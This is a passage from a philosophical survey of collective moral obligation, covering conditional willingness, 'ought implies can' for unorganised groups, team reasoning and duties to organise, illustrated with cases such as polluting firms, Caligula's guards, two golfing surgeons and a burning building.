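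The calculation assumes that the firms decide independently, but they may not have to. The directors could sign a contract that binds them only once all ten have signed. A director who signed it would not risk closing her valve for nothing, so any director willing to stop if the others did would have no reason not to sign.

### Refusal, lack of assurance and fear

Such a contract would not help if one director would keep her valve open even if she were certain that the other nine had closed theirs. She refuses outright, as Slice and Patch do. Other directors are only conditionally willing, and would stop if they were sure enough that the others would too. If everyone is conditionally willing and nobody stops, the problem is that the members don't know enough about what the others will do. The group may really be unable to act if they cannot assure one another.

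Aas illustrates conditional willingness with the bodyguards of the Roman emperor Caligula. He supposes that only the guards can remove Caligula, that they would have to kill him to do it, and that no guard can do it alone. They are under surveillance, so they can't make a plan. A guard who acts without the others' support will suffer horribly. Each guard hates what Caligula does and suspects that the others feel the same, but can't be confident that they would join an attack. Aas thinks the guards as a group still ought to kill Caligula, since they would succeed without much risk if they tried together.

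People who are all conditionally willing to act may still wait for one another forever. Suppose that two guards each resolve "I will strike if you strike". If neither strikes, both have kept their resolutions. Aas notes, following the philosopher Robert Goodin, that each may also need to resolve "I will strike if you are willing to strike if I do". If each guard also resolves this and can see that the other is conditionally willing, they will both strike.

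Some guards may hold back out of fear. A guard who fears only that the others will desert him needs assurance. Another may be too frightened to strike even if he is sure of their support. On Stemplowska's test, fear makes an action infeasible only if no incentive could overcome it. Most people's fear of punishment is not that strong, since they would take the risk for a large enough reward or to save someone they love.

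Fear may still affect what people are obliged to do. Bruno argues in *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing* that duress directly affects whether an action is permissible, not only whether we should blame the person for it. If so, a guard who faces torture may have no duty to strike even though he can. This is consistent with "ought implies can", which doesn't imply that people ought to do everything they can.

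### Could the German army have overthrown Hitler?

Lawford-Smith argues that the German military probably could not have overthrown Hitler. She cites the informants and the penalty for treason, but also the soldiers' fierce loyalty to Hitler and the individual oaths they had sworn to him, which would have made it hard for them even to conceive of a conspiracy. These facts support her conclusion to different degrees. Soldiers who hated the regime but didn't know whom to trust lacked assurance, and perhaps had no way of getting it. But the loyal soldiers didn't want to overthrow Hitler. If their loyalty helped to make the army unable to act, then a group could excuse itself by being devoted to a bad cause. Stemplowska's exception for conscience would not help them either, because a soldier who resists every incentive only because he thinks it wrong to break his oath is still able to break it.

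Wringe agrees that the soldiers could not have acted as a single agent, because they had no effective way to coordinate. But he thinks it may be true that if each of them had tried in the right way, they would have stopped Hitler. If so, they could have stopped him in the sense in which several people can lift a rock together. He expects the objection that it would have been a fluke if every soldier had tried in the right way. He replies that we normally credit people with their lucky successes, as cricket scorers credit batsmen with lucky runs. This reply is weak, because a batsman who scores four runs with a lucky edge hasn't shown that he can play the shot.

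Wringe could give a better reply. It was very unlikely that all the soldiers would turn against Hitler, but if they had, they would not have needed luck to succeed. They would have succeeded in almost any weather and on almost any date. On Collins's analysis, the group's ability to act depends on this, not on how likely the soldiers were to do their parts.

The two philosophers may also have different groups in mind. If "the army" includes the soldiers who would have informed on a plot, then the army itself would have done the informing, and this can't excuse it any more than the directors' refusals can excuse the ten firms. But for a few officers who wanted Hitler dead, the informers were part of the circumstances, like the nine open valves. So the army may have been able to overthrow Hitler even though his opponents within it were not.

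Whether Hitler's opponents in the army could have assassinated him depends partly on whether they could have found one another. Aas suggests that the officers' traditional ideas of honour may have kept them from telling the lies they needed to evade the secret police. If they could have given up these ideas, they might have become willing to act if others would, removed the obstacles to saying so, told one another, and then acted. But Aas agrees that if the obstacles were impossible to overcome, the army could not have assassinated Hitler.

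Some army officers did organize against Hitler. On 20 July 1944 Claus von Stauffenberg left a bomb in a conference room at Hitler's headquarters, and his fellow conspirators tried to seize power in Berlin. Hitler survived, and the coup collapsed within a day. The attempt counts against the claim that nobody in the army could even plan a coup, at least by 1944, but it doesn't show that such a plan was likely to succeed.

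Wringe thinks the soldiers may together have had an obligation to stop Hitler, because we would expect them to feel guilty or ashamed that they had not. He adds that if they had no such obligation, the reason need not be that they were unable to act. It might instead be the danger of betrayal, the effects of fear, or their not knowing that they had an effective way to stop him.

### Can people excuse one another by refusing?

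A person's own unwillingness to do her duty doesn't excuse her from it, but other people's unwillingness sometimes seems to. In *Excused by the unwillingness of others?*, Goodin argues that when several people ought to do something together and some refuse, their refusal excuses another person only if she would genuinely have been willing to do her part if the others had done theirs. So if all of them are unwilling, the others' unwillingness excuses none of them.

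This resolves the puzzle about the ten directors. The one who wants to save the fish has an excuse for leaving her valve open, because she would close it if the others closed theirs. When all ten refuse outright, each can still truthfully say that she could not have saved the fish alone. But that is not why she left her valve open, because she would have left it open even if the others had closed theirs.

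Woodard (2003) goes further in *Group-Based Reasons for Action*, arguing that a person sometimes has a reason to do her part in a valuable group action even if the others are unwilling to do theirs. On this view, the willing director might have some reason to close her valve even though doing so would not save the fish. But a reason is weaker than a duty, and the expense of closing the valve may outweigh this reason.

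Lawford-Smith holds that when an organised group needs every member to act, each must do her part unless she reasonably believes that someone else won't. She discusses a harder case, which she credits to Goodin, in which the members conspire to escape this duty by agreeing that none of them will do her part. Each then has excellent evidence that the others won't act, so she no longer has to do her part. Lawford-Smith accepts this result. She thinks the members are blameworthy for conspiring, but not for failing afterwards to do something that each believes would be futile.

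Aas thinks that having the right beliefs is not enough. He imagines a towing company whose staff care so little about their jobs that nobody checks whether the others would do their parts. He finds it ridiculous to suppose that they could excuse one another by not caring. On his view, each must also be prepared to act if she becomes sufficiently sure that the others would do their parts. The conspirators fail this test, as they fail Goodin's, because they are not prepared to act at all.

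The conspiring directors also differ from the man who locks himself in the bathroom and drops the key out of the window. He can't get out, however much he regrets it. If the ten directors agree over dinner to keep their valves open, they can cancel the agreement the next morning with a few phone calls. The agreement gives them evidence that nobody will act, but they are still able to save the fish.

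But suppose all ten directors regret the agreement during the night, and each assumes the others don't. Each would now close her valve if she thought the rest would do the same, so by Goodin's test each has an excuse for leaving it open the next day. Unless one of them calls the others, the fish will die even though all ten directors are willing to save them.

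## Does "ought implies can" let an unorganised group have obligations?

The ten directors regret their agreement and can still save the fish. If nobody picks up a phone and the fish die, we would naturally say that the ten ought to have saved the fish. But the ten have no board of their own, and some philosophers think that only an agent can have an obligation. These philosophers often appeal to the principle that "ought" implies "can".

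The principle can at most rule out obligations for unorganised groups. Whether it does depends on what it takes for a group to be able to do something, in the principle's sense of "can". The reasons for accepting the principle help to identify that sense.

### Why "ought" should imply "can"

One reason to accept "ought implies can" is that obligations guide action. If a lifeguard has time to reach only one of two drowning swimmers, telling her to save both doesn't help her decide which one to swim to. Impossible demands also seem unfair, since people who fail to meet them face blame they couldn't have avoided. The principle also explains why I'm excused from attending my friend's demonstration if I'm locked in the bathroom.

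Not everyone accepts the principle. In 1984 Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argued that "ought" implies "can" only conversationally. Someone who says "some of the guests have arrived" suggests that others haven't, but her statement is still true if they all have. Similarly, "you ought to come" may suggest that you can, because there would otherwise be little point in saying it, but it can still be true when you can't. Peter Graham also rejected the principle, in 2011. Some of the most troubling examples for the principle concern people who make themselves unable to act. If the man who locks himself in and drops the key out of the window no longer has a duty to attend, he seems to have benefited from his own misconduct.

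Peter Vranas and Bart Streumer have defended the principle by connecting obligations with reasons for action and arguing that nobody has a reason to do what she can't do. Wringe notes that Clayton Littlejohn has attacked a key claim both rely on. But a defender can also deal with the locked-in man directly, since we can blame him for dropping the key without supposing that he still ought to walk through a locked door. The conversational view also fits badly with ordinary excuses, because it implies that what my friend texted me was true and merely pointless to send.

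Wringe grants "ought implies can" for the sake of argument. He points out that if the principle is false, or true only of individuals, one of the main objections to group obligations fails.

Some reasons for accepting "ought implies can" apply to unorganised groups better than others. An unorganised group has no interests apart from those of its members, so an impossible demand on it can be unfair only to them, and whether it is unfair depends on what we blame each of them for. The argument that inability is an excuse carries over easily. In one of Wringe's examples, people who stayed away from a demonstration are told that it was too small to make the news. They reply that there would still have been too few people even if they had all tried to come. This is a good excuse, and they can offer it without being a group agent. The argument that demands must be able to guide action is harder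 to extend, because a demand can guide only someone who receives it and can act on it, and nobody receives demands on behalf of an unorganised group.

### Can an unorganised group try?

Lawford-Smith argued in 2015 that "ought implies can" rules out obligations for such groups. Her argument, which Wringe reconstructs, has four premises:

1. Something has an obligation only if it can do what the obligation requires.
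2. It can do this, in the relevant sense, only if it can try to and would be reasonably likely to succeed.
3. Only agents can try to do things.
4. An unorganised group is not an agent.

It follows that unorganised groups have no obligations. The first three premises also imply the agency principle, the thesis that only agents can have moral obligations.

The fourth premise is true by definition, so a critic who accepts "ought implies can" has to reject the second or the third. Lawford-Smith supports the third by asking whether university students would succeed in protesting if they tried. She finds it hard to say what their trying would involve, because trying requires mental states that an unorganised group doesn't have. Blomberg and Petersson, in *Team reasoning and collective moral obligation*, answer that several agents can together try to do something, since each can try to do their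 part. Ordinary speech supports this, since we say that four strangers tried to lift a rock if they heaved at it and it didn't move. But if thousands of students each set out for a different square on a different day, it would be odd to say that they tried to hold a protest. So some unorganised groups can try, but perhaps only when their members have some idea of a common effort.

Wringe rejects the second premise. He distinguishes the "can of simple agency", which is the ability to try and probably succeed, from the "can of plural agency", which is the sense in which the rock-lifters can lift their rock although they don't form an agent. He thinks the plural sense is the relevant one when we apply "ought implies can" to such people, and he supports this with the case of a sinking boat.

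A boat carrying passengers begins to take on water close to land. Some passengers can easily swim ashore, but others are too old, too young or too injured to. The crew could land the boat with only the non-swimmers aboard, but they are too busy keeping it afloat to give instructions. No single swimmer can save it by jumping out. In one version, the swimmers have time to set up a procedure and decide as a group, while in the other they don't, but each can see what to do.

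In both versions, it seems that the swimmers ought to jump. If they stay in their seats when there is no time to organise, and the others drown, they can hardly say "we had no obligation to save them, because we could not have done it". Yet Lawford-Smith's second and third premises would make this a good excuse, since the swimmers never became an agent.

The case makes it very plausible that a lack of organisation doesn't always make a group unable to act. It doesn't prove that the swimmers had an obligation together, and Wringe claims only to have answered an objection. He finds it attractive, but not necessary, to suppose that each swimmer ought to jump because the swimmers together ought to keep the boat afloat. Someone who prefers to speak only of individuals' obligations can say that each ought to jump because jumping is easy and lightens the boat.

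This simpler explanation works less well if we add some numbers. Suppose there are twelve swimmers and the boat will stay afloat if at least ten of them leave. If all twelve stay, each can truthfully say that jumping out would have saved nobody. The simpler explanation then doesn't identify what anyone did wrong, although something obviously went wrong. An individualist could reply that each swimmer should have been ready to jump, and that the first to do so might well have prompted the others to follow.

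Lawford-Smith replies in this way to Virginia Held's well-known example, in which the passengers in a subway car watch one man kill another, although any two or more of them could probably have stopped him. People can often act together without a leader by noticing and adapting to what others are doing. Lawford-Smith suggests that either their shared norms have already made them something like a group agent, or their individual duties to be responsive to one another account for everything we want to say about the case. She is more confident of the second answer. On that view, the passengers could have stopped the killing, but we don't need a further obligation belonging to all of them.

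### Collins's argument from decisions

Someone can accept that unorganised groups have abilities and still deny that they have obligations. Collins thinks that such groups have many abilities, but she argues that they can't make decisions, and that only something that can make decisions can have obligations. She applies this argument to large groups that clearly aren't agents, such as humanity. She follows Carol Rovane in holding that a group is an agent only if it is committed to rational unity, which means arriving at consistent beliefs, preferences and so on for the group as a whole.

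Collins argues that a group without a commitment to unity has not decided anything even if all its members make the same decision, mainly because each member still has the final say over her own decision. Suppose every human being decides to aim at halting climate change. Perhaps one person raises a banner, others join when they see it, and the latecomers strengthen the resolve of those who came first. Even then, Collins holds, saying "humanity decided" explains no more than saying "each human decided". A majority could decide for humanity only if humanity had a rule that a majority is enough, and having such a rule would imply a commitment to unity.

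Debate gives people more influence over one another. The users of an internet forum might argue until they all adopt the same aim. But Collins thinks that each user still makes her own decision, even if some are partly responsible for what others decide. A user who says "I'll do whatever others in this forum do" is following the decisions of other individuals, not a decision by the forum.

The hardest case for Collins comes from the philosopher David Velleman. One person says "I'll go for a walk if you will", and the other answers "Then I will". Neither statement settles anything without the other, so Velleman concludes that the speakers together settle what both of them will do. If he is right, they seem to have made a decision that neither made alone.

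Collins considers a driver who decides to turn left if the car in front does. His turn results from both drivers' decisions, but the driver in front knows nothing about the other's decision, so he has hardly taken part in a joint one. Velleman would exclude this case because he requires the speakers to make their statements openly, one in response to the other. Collins therefore asks whether the whole exchange could be a decision. Velleman defines a decision as a representation that causes behaviour by representing itself as causing it, and Collins doubts that a string of remarks represents itself as anything.

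This last step is not decisive, because Velleman could say that the two speakers made the decision, not their conversation. But even if he is right about couples, nothing like his procedure is in place for everyone on Earth. In principle, a million people could sign the sort of conditional contract that was open to the ten directors, but humanity has never exchanged commitments of this kind.

Collins defends her other premise, that obligations require a decision-maker, by drawing on work by P. F. Strawson and Stephen Darwall about how people address one another. We make demands of adults, firms and states, which can decide how to respond, but not of infants or volcanoes. She also argues that the function of obligations is to guide action, and that they do this by prompting decisions, whether people work out their obligations themselves or hear about them from someone else.

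Collins argues against the idea that a group that can't make decisions has obligations but is always excused from meeting them. Someone excused from an obligation usually still owes something, such as an apology or compensation. For example, a guest who misses a wedding because of a train strike should still send an apology. Something that can't make decisions never owes an apology or compensation, which suggests that it had no obligation to begin with.

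Wringe answers the point about how people address one another. A demand must be addressed to someone who can respond, but "you" can be plural. A parent who says "carry that table inside, both of you" is addressing two agents, not a third agent made up of both. On this view, an obligation could have several bearers, each of whom can make decisions.

Collins allows that this proposal may work for two people but rejects it for humanity. She imagines God or aliens blasting the words "halt climate change" from a giant loudspeaker. Any listener would naturally feel that the demand overestimates their powers, and could not base a decision on it without much more thought. Collins concludes that humanity can probably alleviate global warming but has no obligation to do so. In her view, each agent has an obligation that arises from the problem, but none has an obligation to solve it.

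Whether such a message can guide people depends more on whether they can tell what their parts are than on how many of them there are. No resident can "end the epidemic" alone, either. But if the loudspeaker adds "by having the injection at your nearest clinic", ten million people know what to do. A farmer, an engineer and a finance minister could not learn how to halt climate change from a similar addition, because their parts differ and depend on one another.

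A critic can reply that people in the epidemic learn what to do only from the added words, so the group's obligation gives them no guidance. Lawford-Smith similarly thinks that talk of a group's obligations is unhelpful when it doesn't tell the members what to do, and unnecessary when they are already likely to act. To answer this, we would need a case in which people can find out what to do by asking what they ought to do together, but not by asking what each of them ought to do.

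### When "What ought I to do?" has no answer

Blomberg and Petersson offer such a case. Three children are trapped in a burning building, one in the first room and two in the second. Two neighbours, Agnetha and Benny, arrive from opposite sides. They can't communicate, each has time to reach only one room, and the rescue will fail unless they choose the same one. Both know all this, and each knows that the other does.

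| | Benny goes to the first room | Benny goes to the second room |
|---|---|---|
| **Agnetha goes to the first room** | one child saved | nobody saved |
| **Agnetha goes to the second room** | nobody saved | two children saved |

Unlike Ada and Ben, who had two equally good places to meet, Agnetha and Benny have one plan that is clearly better. They should both go to the second room. But where each of them individually ought to go depends on the other. If Benny is heading for the first room, Agnetha should go there too. On the standard theory of individual rationality, they need only match, which doesn't determine where either should go.

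Perhaps Agnetha should treat Benny's two choices as equally likely. She can then expect to save 0.5 × 2 = 1 child by going to the second room and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 by going to the first, so she should choose the second. Blomberg and Petersson object that Agnetha knows Benny can do the same calculation. She should therefore think him more likely to go to the second room, which contradicts her initial estimate. This objection is not conclusive, since people often begin with a provisional estimate and then revise it. In earlier work, Collins described reasoners whose confidence in one another increases step by step in this way. Blomberg and Petersson accept that people may reason this way but doubt that it is rational.

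They think Agnetha should ask a different question, namely what *we* ought to do. The answer is to save the two children, and she can then do her part in that. Decision theorists call this team reasoning. It doesn't require the two neighbours to form a group agent, because all the reasoning takes place in Agnetha's head and in Benny's. On this basis, Blomberg and Petersson propose that several people have a moral obligation together to do something if and only if:

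- doing it would bring about the morally best outcome available;
- they have the joint ability to do it in the circumstances;
- each of them is able, in the circumstances, to see the situation from the group's point of view, work out what the group ought to do, and recognise this as something the group could do.

If this is right, obligations can guide action even when no group makes decisions. "Save the two children!" is a demand on Agnetha and Benny together, and each can act on it. The members only need to be capable of team reasoning. Schwenkenbecher holds a similar view but also requires each member to have an individual obligation to reason this way. Blomberg and Petersson compare the group's obligation to the obligation to keep a promise, which presupposes that a person can remember the promise. She may have no separate obligation to remember it, though, and remembering isn't directly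 under her control.

The proposal doesn't easily extend to humanity. In the burning building case, each neighbour is indispensable and can identify the other, and there are no other emergencies to attend to. Blomberg and Petersson note that large problems usually lack these features, and are somewhat sceptical about generalising from small cases to large ones. They deny that people picked at random from the world's population would have a collective obligation just because each is capable of team reasoning in general.

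Schwenkenbecher made a similar distinction in 2013. According to Wringe, she accepted that some unorganised groups have duties but denied that humanity has any, because its members can't coordinate appropriately. Wringe thinks her objection fails, though he doesn't argue the point in his paper on "ought implies can". In her 2021 book, which Collins quotes, Schwenkenbecher says that ordinary citizens' obligations concerning problems such as poverty will often be collective only in a weak sense. What the group should do determines what each citizen should do, but the obligations belong to the individual citizens.

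Albertzart accepts that people have joint abilities but denies that these support an irreducibly collective form of "ought implies can". This fits her relational account. If the group has no ability of its own, it can't meet the "can" condition for having an obligation of its own. Each person's duty to contribute depends on what that person can do with the others.

This account can describe most of what happens in the burning building. Agnetha can save the two children with Benny, he can save them with her, and each ought to do so. But it's less clear that the account can explain why each ought to go to the second room when neither knows where the other is going. Each seems to have that obligation because going there is the better plan for both of them.

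### Two surgeons who both play golf

Agnetha and Benny are both willing to help, but Slice and Patch, the surgeons in Estlund's case, are not. Each knows that the other is going to play golf, so Slice is right not to cut and Patch is right not to stitch, because either acting alone would turn a painless death into an agonising one. Each does the best thing available, yet the patient dies of a condition that a simple operation would have cured.

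It seems true that the two surgeons ought to operate, but false that Slice ought to cut or that Patch ought to stitch. Mellor and Shea, in *What Are We to Do?*, also describe the reverse case. Amy and Brad have each booked a day at a spa on one of the rare Saturdays when their grandmother may have visitors. She has dementia, and more than one visit in a day upsets her. Amy ought to visit, since Brad isn't going, and Brad ought to visit, since Amy isn't. But it is false that Amy and Brad ought to visit, because two visits would be worse for her than none.

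There are several ways to understand the sentence "Slice and Patch ought to operate":

| Reading | What the sentence means | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Distributive | Slice ought to cut, and Patch ought to stitch | Either surgeon, acting alone, would cause an agonising death |
| Conditional | Each ought to do their part if the other will | Both surgeons comply by playing golf |
| Group agent | An agent composed of Slice and Patch ought to operate | The two surgeons have not formed an agent |
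| Evaluative | It would be best if the operation took place | This doesn't tell anyone to do anything |
| Joint | Slice and Patch together ought to operate | It is unclear how an "ought" can apply to two people without applying to either |

The evaluative reading is the most serious rival to the joint one. "There ought to be less suffering in the world" describes how things would ideally be, without giving anyone a task. Mellor and Shea borrow Mark Schroeder's example of Luckless Larry, who has had such bad luck that he ought to win the lottery. This may be true even though Larry can't make himself win, because it means only that it would be good if he won.

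They argue that the truth of the sentence about the surgeons, by contrast, depends on what the surgeons can do. Suppose Slice has injured his hand and can't cut. It would still be best if the operation took place, but we no longer want to say that Slice and Patch ought to operate. So the original sentence seems to be an instruction to the surgeons, subject to a joint form of "ought implies can".

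A defender of the evaluative reading could reply that people often rank only outcomes that are still available, so the injury removes the best one from the ranking. But this reply would make it hard to explain why Larry ought to win the lottery, since he can't bring that about either. And a flood that drowned the patient would be just as bad as the surgeons playing golf, but we wouldn't say that anyone had done wrong.

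Mellor and Shea also offer two proposals for how a joint "ought" could work. The first treats "ought" as a non-distributive predicate, like "outweigh" in "Kim and Paul outweigh Mark". The second uses Kratzer's theory, on which we evaluate an "ought" claim by ranking the situations compatible with the facts held fixed and asking what happens in the best ones. Mellor and Shea add that if the person or people in question can do something, we must not hold fixed that they won't do it. Without this rule, a billionaire could free himself from having to file a tax return by announcing that he will never file one.

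The rule gives the right results for the surgeons. When we ask what Slice ought to do, we hold fixed that Patch plays golf and leave open whether Slice does. That leaves two situations. If Slice cuts alone, the patient dies in agony, and if neither surgeon acts, he dies painlessly. The second is better, so Slice ought not to cut. When we ask what Slice and Patch ought to do together, we leave open whether either plays golf. All four situations remain, and in the best one the surgeons operate.

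We treated the directors' refusals the same way when we asked what one could do and what all ten could do. "Ought" and "can" therefore change together when we move from one person to several. This removes the apparent contradiction in saying that two people ought to do something when neither ought to do her part. But we still have to ask whether the two people have an *obligation*, because "ought" is broader. For example, a traveller with a day in Rome ought to see the Pantheon but has no duty to do so.

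### An "ought" that asks nothing new of anyone

In *What We Together Ought to Do*, Dietz (2016) writes about reasons rather than obligations, and argues that groups can have reasons that their members lack. In one of his examples, two people shoot an innocent victim, either shot alone would have killed him, and each of them would have fired whatever the other did. Neither shooter individually made the difference between the victim's life and death, but together they did, and Dietz thinks that this gave them a strong reason, as a group, not to shoot. His claims cover any people who could make a sincere agreement and carry it out, even if they never do. This clearly includes the two surgeons, but it is much less clear that it includes humanity.

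A group's reason to act might have no effect on what its members ought to do. According to Dietz, a member has a reason to do her part only if the others will do theirs. On this view, if two people ought to paint a house together and one walks off, the other has no reason to go on mixing the paint. Woodard thinks that a member sometimes has a reason to do her part even when the others refuse.

Dietz objects that this could lead to disaster. Suppose a million lives are in danger. If two people both choose option B, they will save everyone, and if they both choose option A, they will save 100. If they choose differently, everyone will die. One of them will definitely choose A. Let the strength of a reason to save lives equal the number of lives. The pair then has a reason of strength 1,000,000 to choose B together. If the second person still has even a thousandth of this reason despite the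 first person's refusal, she has a reason of strength 1,000 to choose B and one of only 100 to choose A. It would follow that she ought to choose B, which saves no one, when choosing A would save 100 people. Woodard could cap the strength of such reasons, but Dietz thinks any particular cap would be arbitrary.

The group's reason doesn't count for much more when its members cooperate. If a rescuer's help will save a swimmer, she already has a reason of her own to help. Dietz holds that the group's reason to save the same swimmer doesn't add to hers, because that would count one life twice. If the group's reason did add to hers, she ought to prefer a joint rescue to an equally good rescue she could carry out alone. He concludes that a group's general reasons to do good might never change what any individual ought to do, though its other reasons, such as reasons not to harm people, sometimes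 can. He still thinks it is worth saying what we together ought to do, even when this has no implications for individuals.

The surgeons show why it might be worth saying that the pair ought to operate. While Patch refuses to stitch, no true claim about the pair gives Slice a reason to pick up a scalpel. But if a nurse finds them both on the golf course, she should tell them both that they ought to come back and operate. It would be foolish to take each aside and tell him, correctly, that he ought not to treat the patient alone. If they ignore her, each can truthfully tell the patient's family that acting alone would only have made the death worse, but not that the two of them were unable to save him.

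## What must each member do, and can an unorganised group be able to organise itself?

Slice can do nothing useful in the operating theatre while Patch refuses to stitch. In other groups, a member can do some good whatever the others do, so what a group's obligation requires of each member depends on how the contributions combine. Lawford-Smith distinguishes four cases, which we can illustrate with the piano in the stairwell. A member's "share" is a part of the task suited to his strength.

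| Kind of case | Example | What each member ought to do |
|---|---|---|
| Every contribution helps ("incremental good") | Each man who pushes at the piano eases the child's pain a little | His share, whatever he expects of the others |
| The task needs everyone ("joint necessity") | The piano will rise only if all four men lift | His share, unless he reasonably believes that at least one other man won't do his |
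| The task needs enough people ("threshold good") | Any four of the company's eight men can lift the piano | His share, unless he reasonably believes that enough others will do theirs |
| The task needs enough people, and extra people do harm ("threshold good with harm") | Four of the eight can lift it, but a fifth would get in their way | His share, unless he reasonably believes that so many others will do theirs that his help would do harm |

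The rule for threshold goods can require futile effort. If seven of the eight men have run away, the one who remains doesn't believe that enough others will lift, so the rule requires him to lift alone. Lawford-Smith made these obligations conditional to avoid such efforts. Both threshold rules need a further exception for someone who reasonably believes that too few others will help.

When extra people do harm, the men also need a way to choose who lifts. If all eight decide at once and each steps forward with probability 0.5, the chance that exactly four do so is 70/256, or about 0.27. That is the best chance they can get if they all use the same probability. They can avoid the problem by stepping forward one at a time, since each can then see how many are already lifting.

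### How everyone can comply while the group fails

Lawford-Smith's rules require Kewa to lift *unless* he *reasonably* believes that the others won't, so he has to lift even if he has no idea what they will do. If he had to lift only if he believed that the others would, he could escape the duty by stubbornly refusing to believe it, even while Tom, Mark and Jonno were bending over their corners, waiting for him.

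She takes the obligation to cover the whole conditional. Write *B* for "he reasonably believes that another member won't do his share" and *S* for "he does his share". His obligation is then:

*O*(*B* or *S*)

He breaks the obligation only if he lacks the belief and doesn't do his share. If he has the belief and looks for other help instead, he has fulfilled it. On a narrower reading, "if not *B*, then *O*(*S*)", a man with the belief would have no obligation to fulfil.

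All four men can therefore comply while the child dies. Suppose an earlier accident gave each of them good evidence that at least one of the others will panic and run. Each reasonably concludes that lifting is hopeless and goes to look for help. In the threshold case, the eight men could fail for the opposite reason, if each reasonably but wrongly believed that four others were already on their way. The company was able to lift the piano and ought to have done so. Lawford-Smith concludes that the company is blameworthy even though none of its members is.

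Lawford-Smith thinks a group can fail to meet its obligation even when every member has done his part. This may seem impossible, because if eight people each eat their slice of a cake, no cake is left. She replies that the parts would be guaranteed to add up like this only if each member had to do his part whatever the others did, and Kewa would then have to go on pushing at the piano after everyone else had fled. She also thinks that such blameless failures are uncommon, partly because she counts persuading the others as part of a member's share. If Kewa could have stopped the others from running by shouting "take a corner!", it was hardly reasonable for him to act on his belief that they wouldn't lift.

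Aas objects that the rule for tasks that need several people is sometimes too demanding. Each of Caligula's bodyguards can't be confident that the others would support him, but he can't reasonably believe that they wouldn't. The rule would then require him to strike, whatever the danger. Aas instead requires members to be ready to act, which lets an unsure guard hold back. How sure he must be depends on what would happen if he were wrong, so someone helping to lift a piano can be much less sure than a guard. But this requirement leaves the same gap between the group and its members, because every guard could be ready to strike and Caligula could still survive.

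### Can strangers be responsible for failing to organise?

These rules share out an obligation that a company already has. If the removal men flee and four strangers come up the stairs, there is no company whose obligation they could share. Lawford-Smith adds that a group that doesn't exist has no obligations, so any duty the strangers have to form a group can't come from that future group's obligation to lift the piano. If they ought to organise, it must be because lifting the piano would be good and organising would make it more likely.

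Virginia Held argued in *Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?* (1970) that strangers can be responsible together for failing to act. She set two conditions, which Doan quotes in *Collective Inaction and Collective Epistemic Agency*. The action must be obvious to a reasonable person, and its expected outcome must be clearly favourable. In her example, passengers in a subway car meet both conditions if they can easily see that two or more of them could overpower an attacker.

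Sometimes people can see that they must do something but not what. Held thought that they may then be responsible instead for failing to form a group that could decide. In her example, someone thinks that a political system obviously has to change but doesn't know how. He may consider himself responsible for the failure of the people around him to become a group that could settle the question.

Held also claimed that if such a collection is responsible for a failure, every member is, though perhaps to different degrees. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, tests this with another version of the subway case, in which the attacker is too strong for any one passenger. One passenger calls the police and asks the others to help her stop the attacker, but they avoid her eyes. By the time the police arrive at the next station, the victim has suffered further harm.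 This passenger deserves no blame, rather than just less than the others. But we can't say that only the others failed to act together, because they should have acted together with her.

Schmid concludes that the failure belongs to all the passengers, but the blame falls on those who refused. He explains this by a shared awareness of what "we" are failing to do. We may not need that explanation if a willing passenger's share of the task included trying to persuade the others. In that case she did her share and the group still failed, as in Lawford-Smith's removal company example.

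Doan objects that the condition of obviousness would excuse people from working on the problems that most need their attention, because nobody would have to look for a solution that wasn't already clear. Held's claim about failing to organise partly answers this, since it applies to people who don't yet know what to do. But Doan is right that the standard examples are unusually simple. They involve a helpless victim, bystanders who had no part in causing the harm, a single action that would solve the problem, and little risk, so our confidence about the subway case doesn't automatically carry over to climate change.

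### What a duty to organise requires of one person

In *Collectives' Duties and Collectivisation Duties* (2013), Collins asks what individuals owe when only a group agent could do what is needed and no such agent exists. She denies that unorganised groups have duties and doubts that an individual can have a duty to do what only a group can do, so it seems that nobody has a duty to do what is needed. Her solution is that individuals have collectivisation duties, which are duties to take steps towards forming a group agent. Once formed, that agent has a duty to do what is needed.

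In Collins's original version of Aas's beach case, the only way to save the swimmer is to form a human chain. A woman on the beach can't form a chain alone, but she can shout that someone is drowning, offer to go in if others will hold on to her, and urge a hesitant man to join. If someone else has already started a workable chain, she should join it rather than propose a slightly better one, because two incomplete chains may save nobody.

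The plan also has to be workable given what the others will do. Lawford-Smith discusses a similar problem about a professor who is asked to review a book but won't write the review even if he accepts. She says he should accept and write it rather than refuse, because he is able to. The woman on the beach is in a different position if she has good reason to think that people in the middle of the chain will let go. She can't make them hold on, and those beyond the break might drown, so she shouldn't start that chain. But the beachgoers together still ought to form one and hold on.

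A group agent isn't always necessary. Schwenkenbecher thinks people can sometimes rescue someone through joint action alone, and Collins's later account also allows for this. According to a review of her book *Group Duties* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, when no other group is better able to help, members of an unorganised group have a duty to respond to one another with a view to producing the outcome *or* forming the group agent. So if lifeguards are already in the water, the woman may only have to keep out of their way. Collins (2019) also argues that individuals have a duty to signal their willingness to coordinate when they could do more good together than separately.

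Aas raises a problem for collectivisation duties. Suppose the beachgoers are all so lazy that none would respond to an appeal for help. Nobody could then achieve anything by trying to organise the others, so it is hard to see why anyone should have a duty to try. He prefers to say that the group fails to save the swimmer, because its members aren't ready to help.

Collins can reasonably reply that people on a beach seldom know that everyone else is hopelessly lazy, and that shouting takes almost no effort. If one of them shouts and nobody moves, she has done what she could, like Schmid's passenger, and the others have failed in their duty to respond to her. Aas's objection is strongest if everyone already knows that appeals are useless. But even then, Collins could use her later principle to argue that each person ought to be willing to respond.

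### Does organising wait for more organising?

Collectivisation duties face a further difficulty, because organising a group takes several people and is therefore itself a collective action. If I have to help organise only when I reasonably believe that the others will, I may wait for evidence that they are willing. If we need to organise to produce that evidence, the same condition applies to my helping with that. Lawford-Smith points out that this regress stops only where a person believes that the others will do their shares. She adds in a note that the duty to organise might not depend on beliefs in this way, because her rules concern groups that already exist.

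Aas denies that organising requires a separate duty. If a restaurant takes only cash, a diner who ought to be ready to pay ought to be ready to pay in cash. Similarly, if the beachgoers can save the swimmer only by organising, each person's duty to be ready to help includes being ready to help organise. This leaves fewer duties to explain, but fulfilling them doesn't guarantee a rescue, because people who are all ready to organise if the others are may still sit and watch one another.

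On the beach, some steps in organising don't need anyone else's cooperation, contrary to what the regress assumes. The woman can shout whether or not anyone answers, and a man can answer whether or not anyone else does. Each offer of help makes it a little more likely that enough people will come forward, so offers resemble contributions to an incremental good. Lawford-Smith's rule for such goods is unconditional, so if it applies here, nobody may wait for others to offer help before offering her own.

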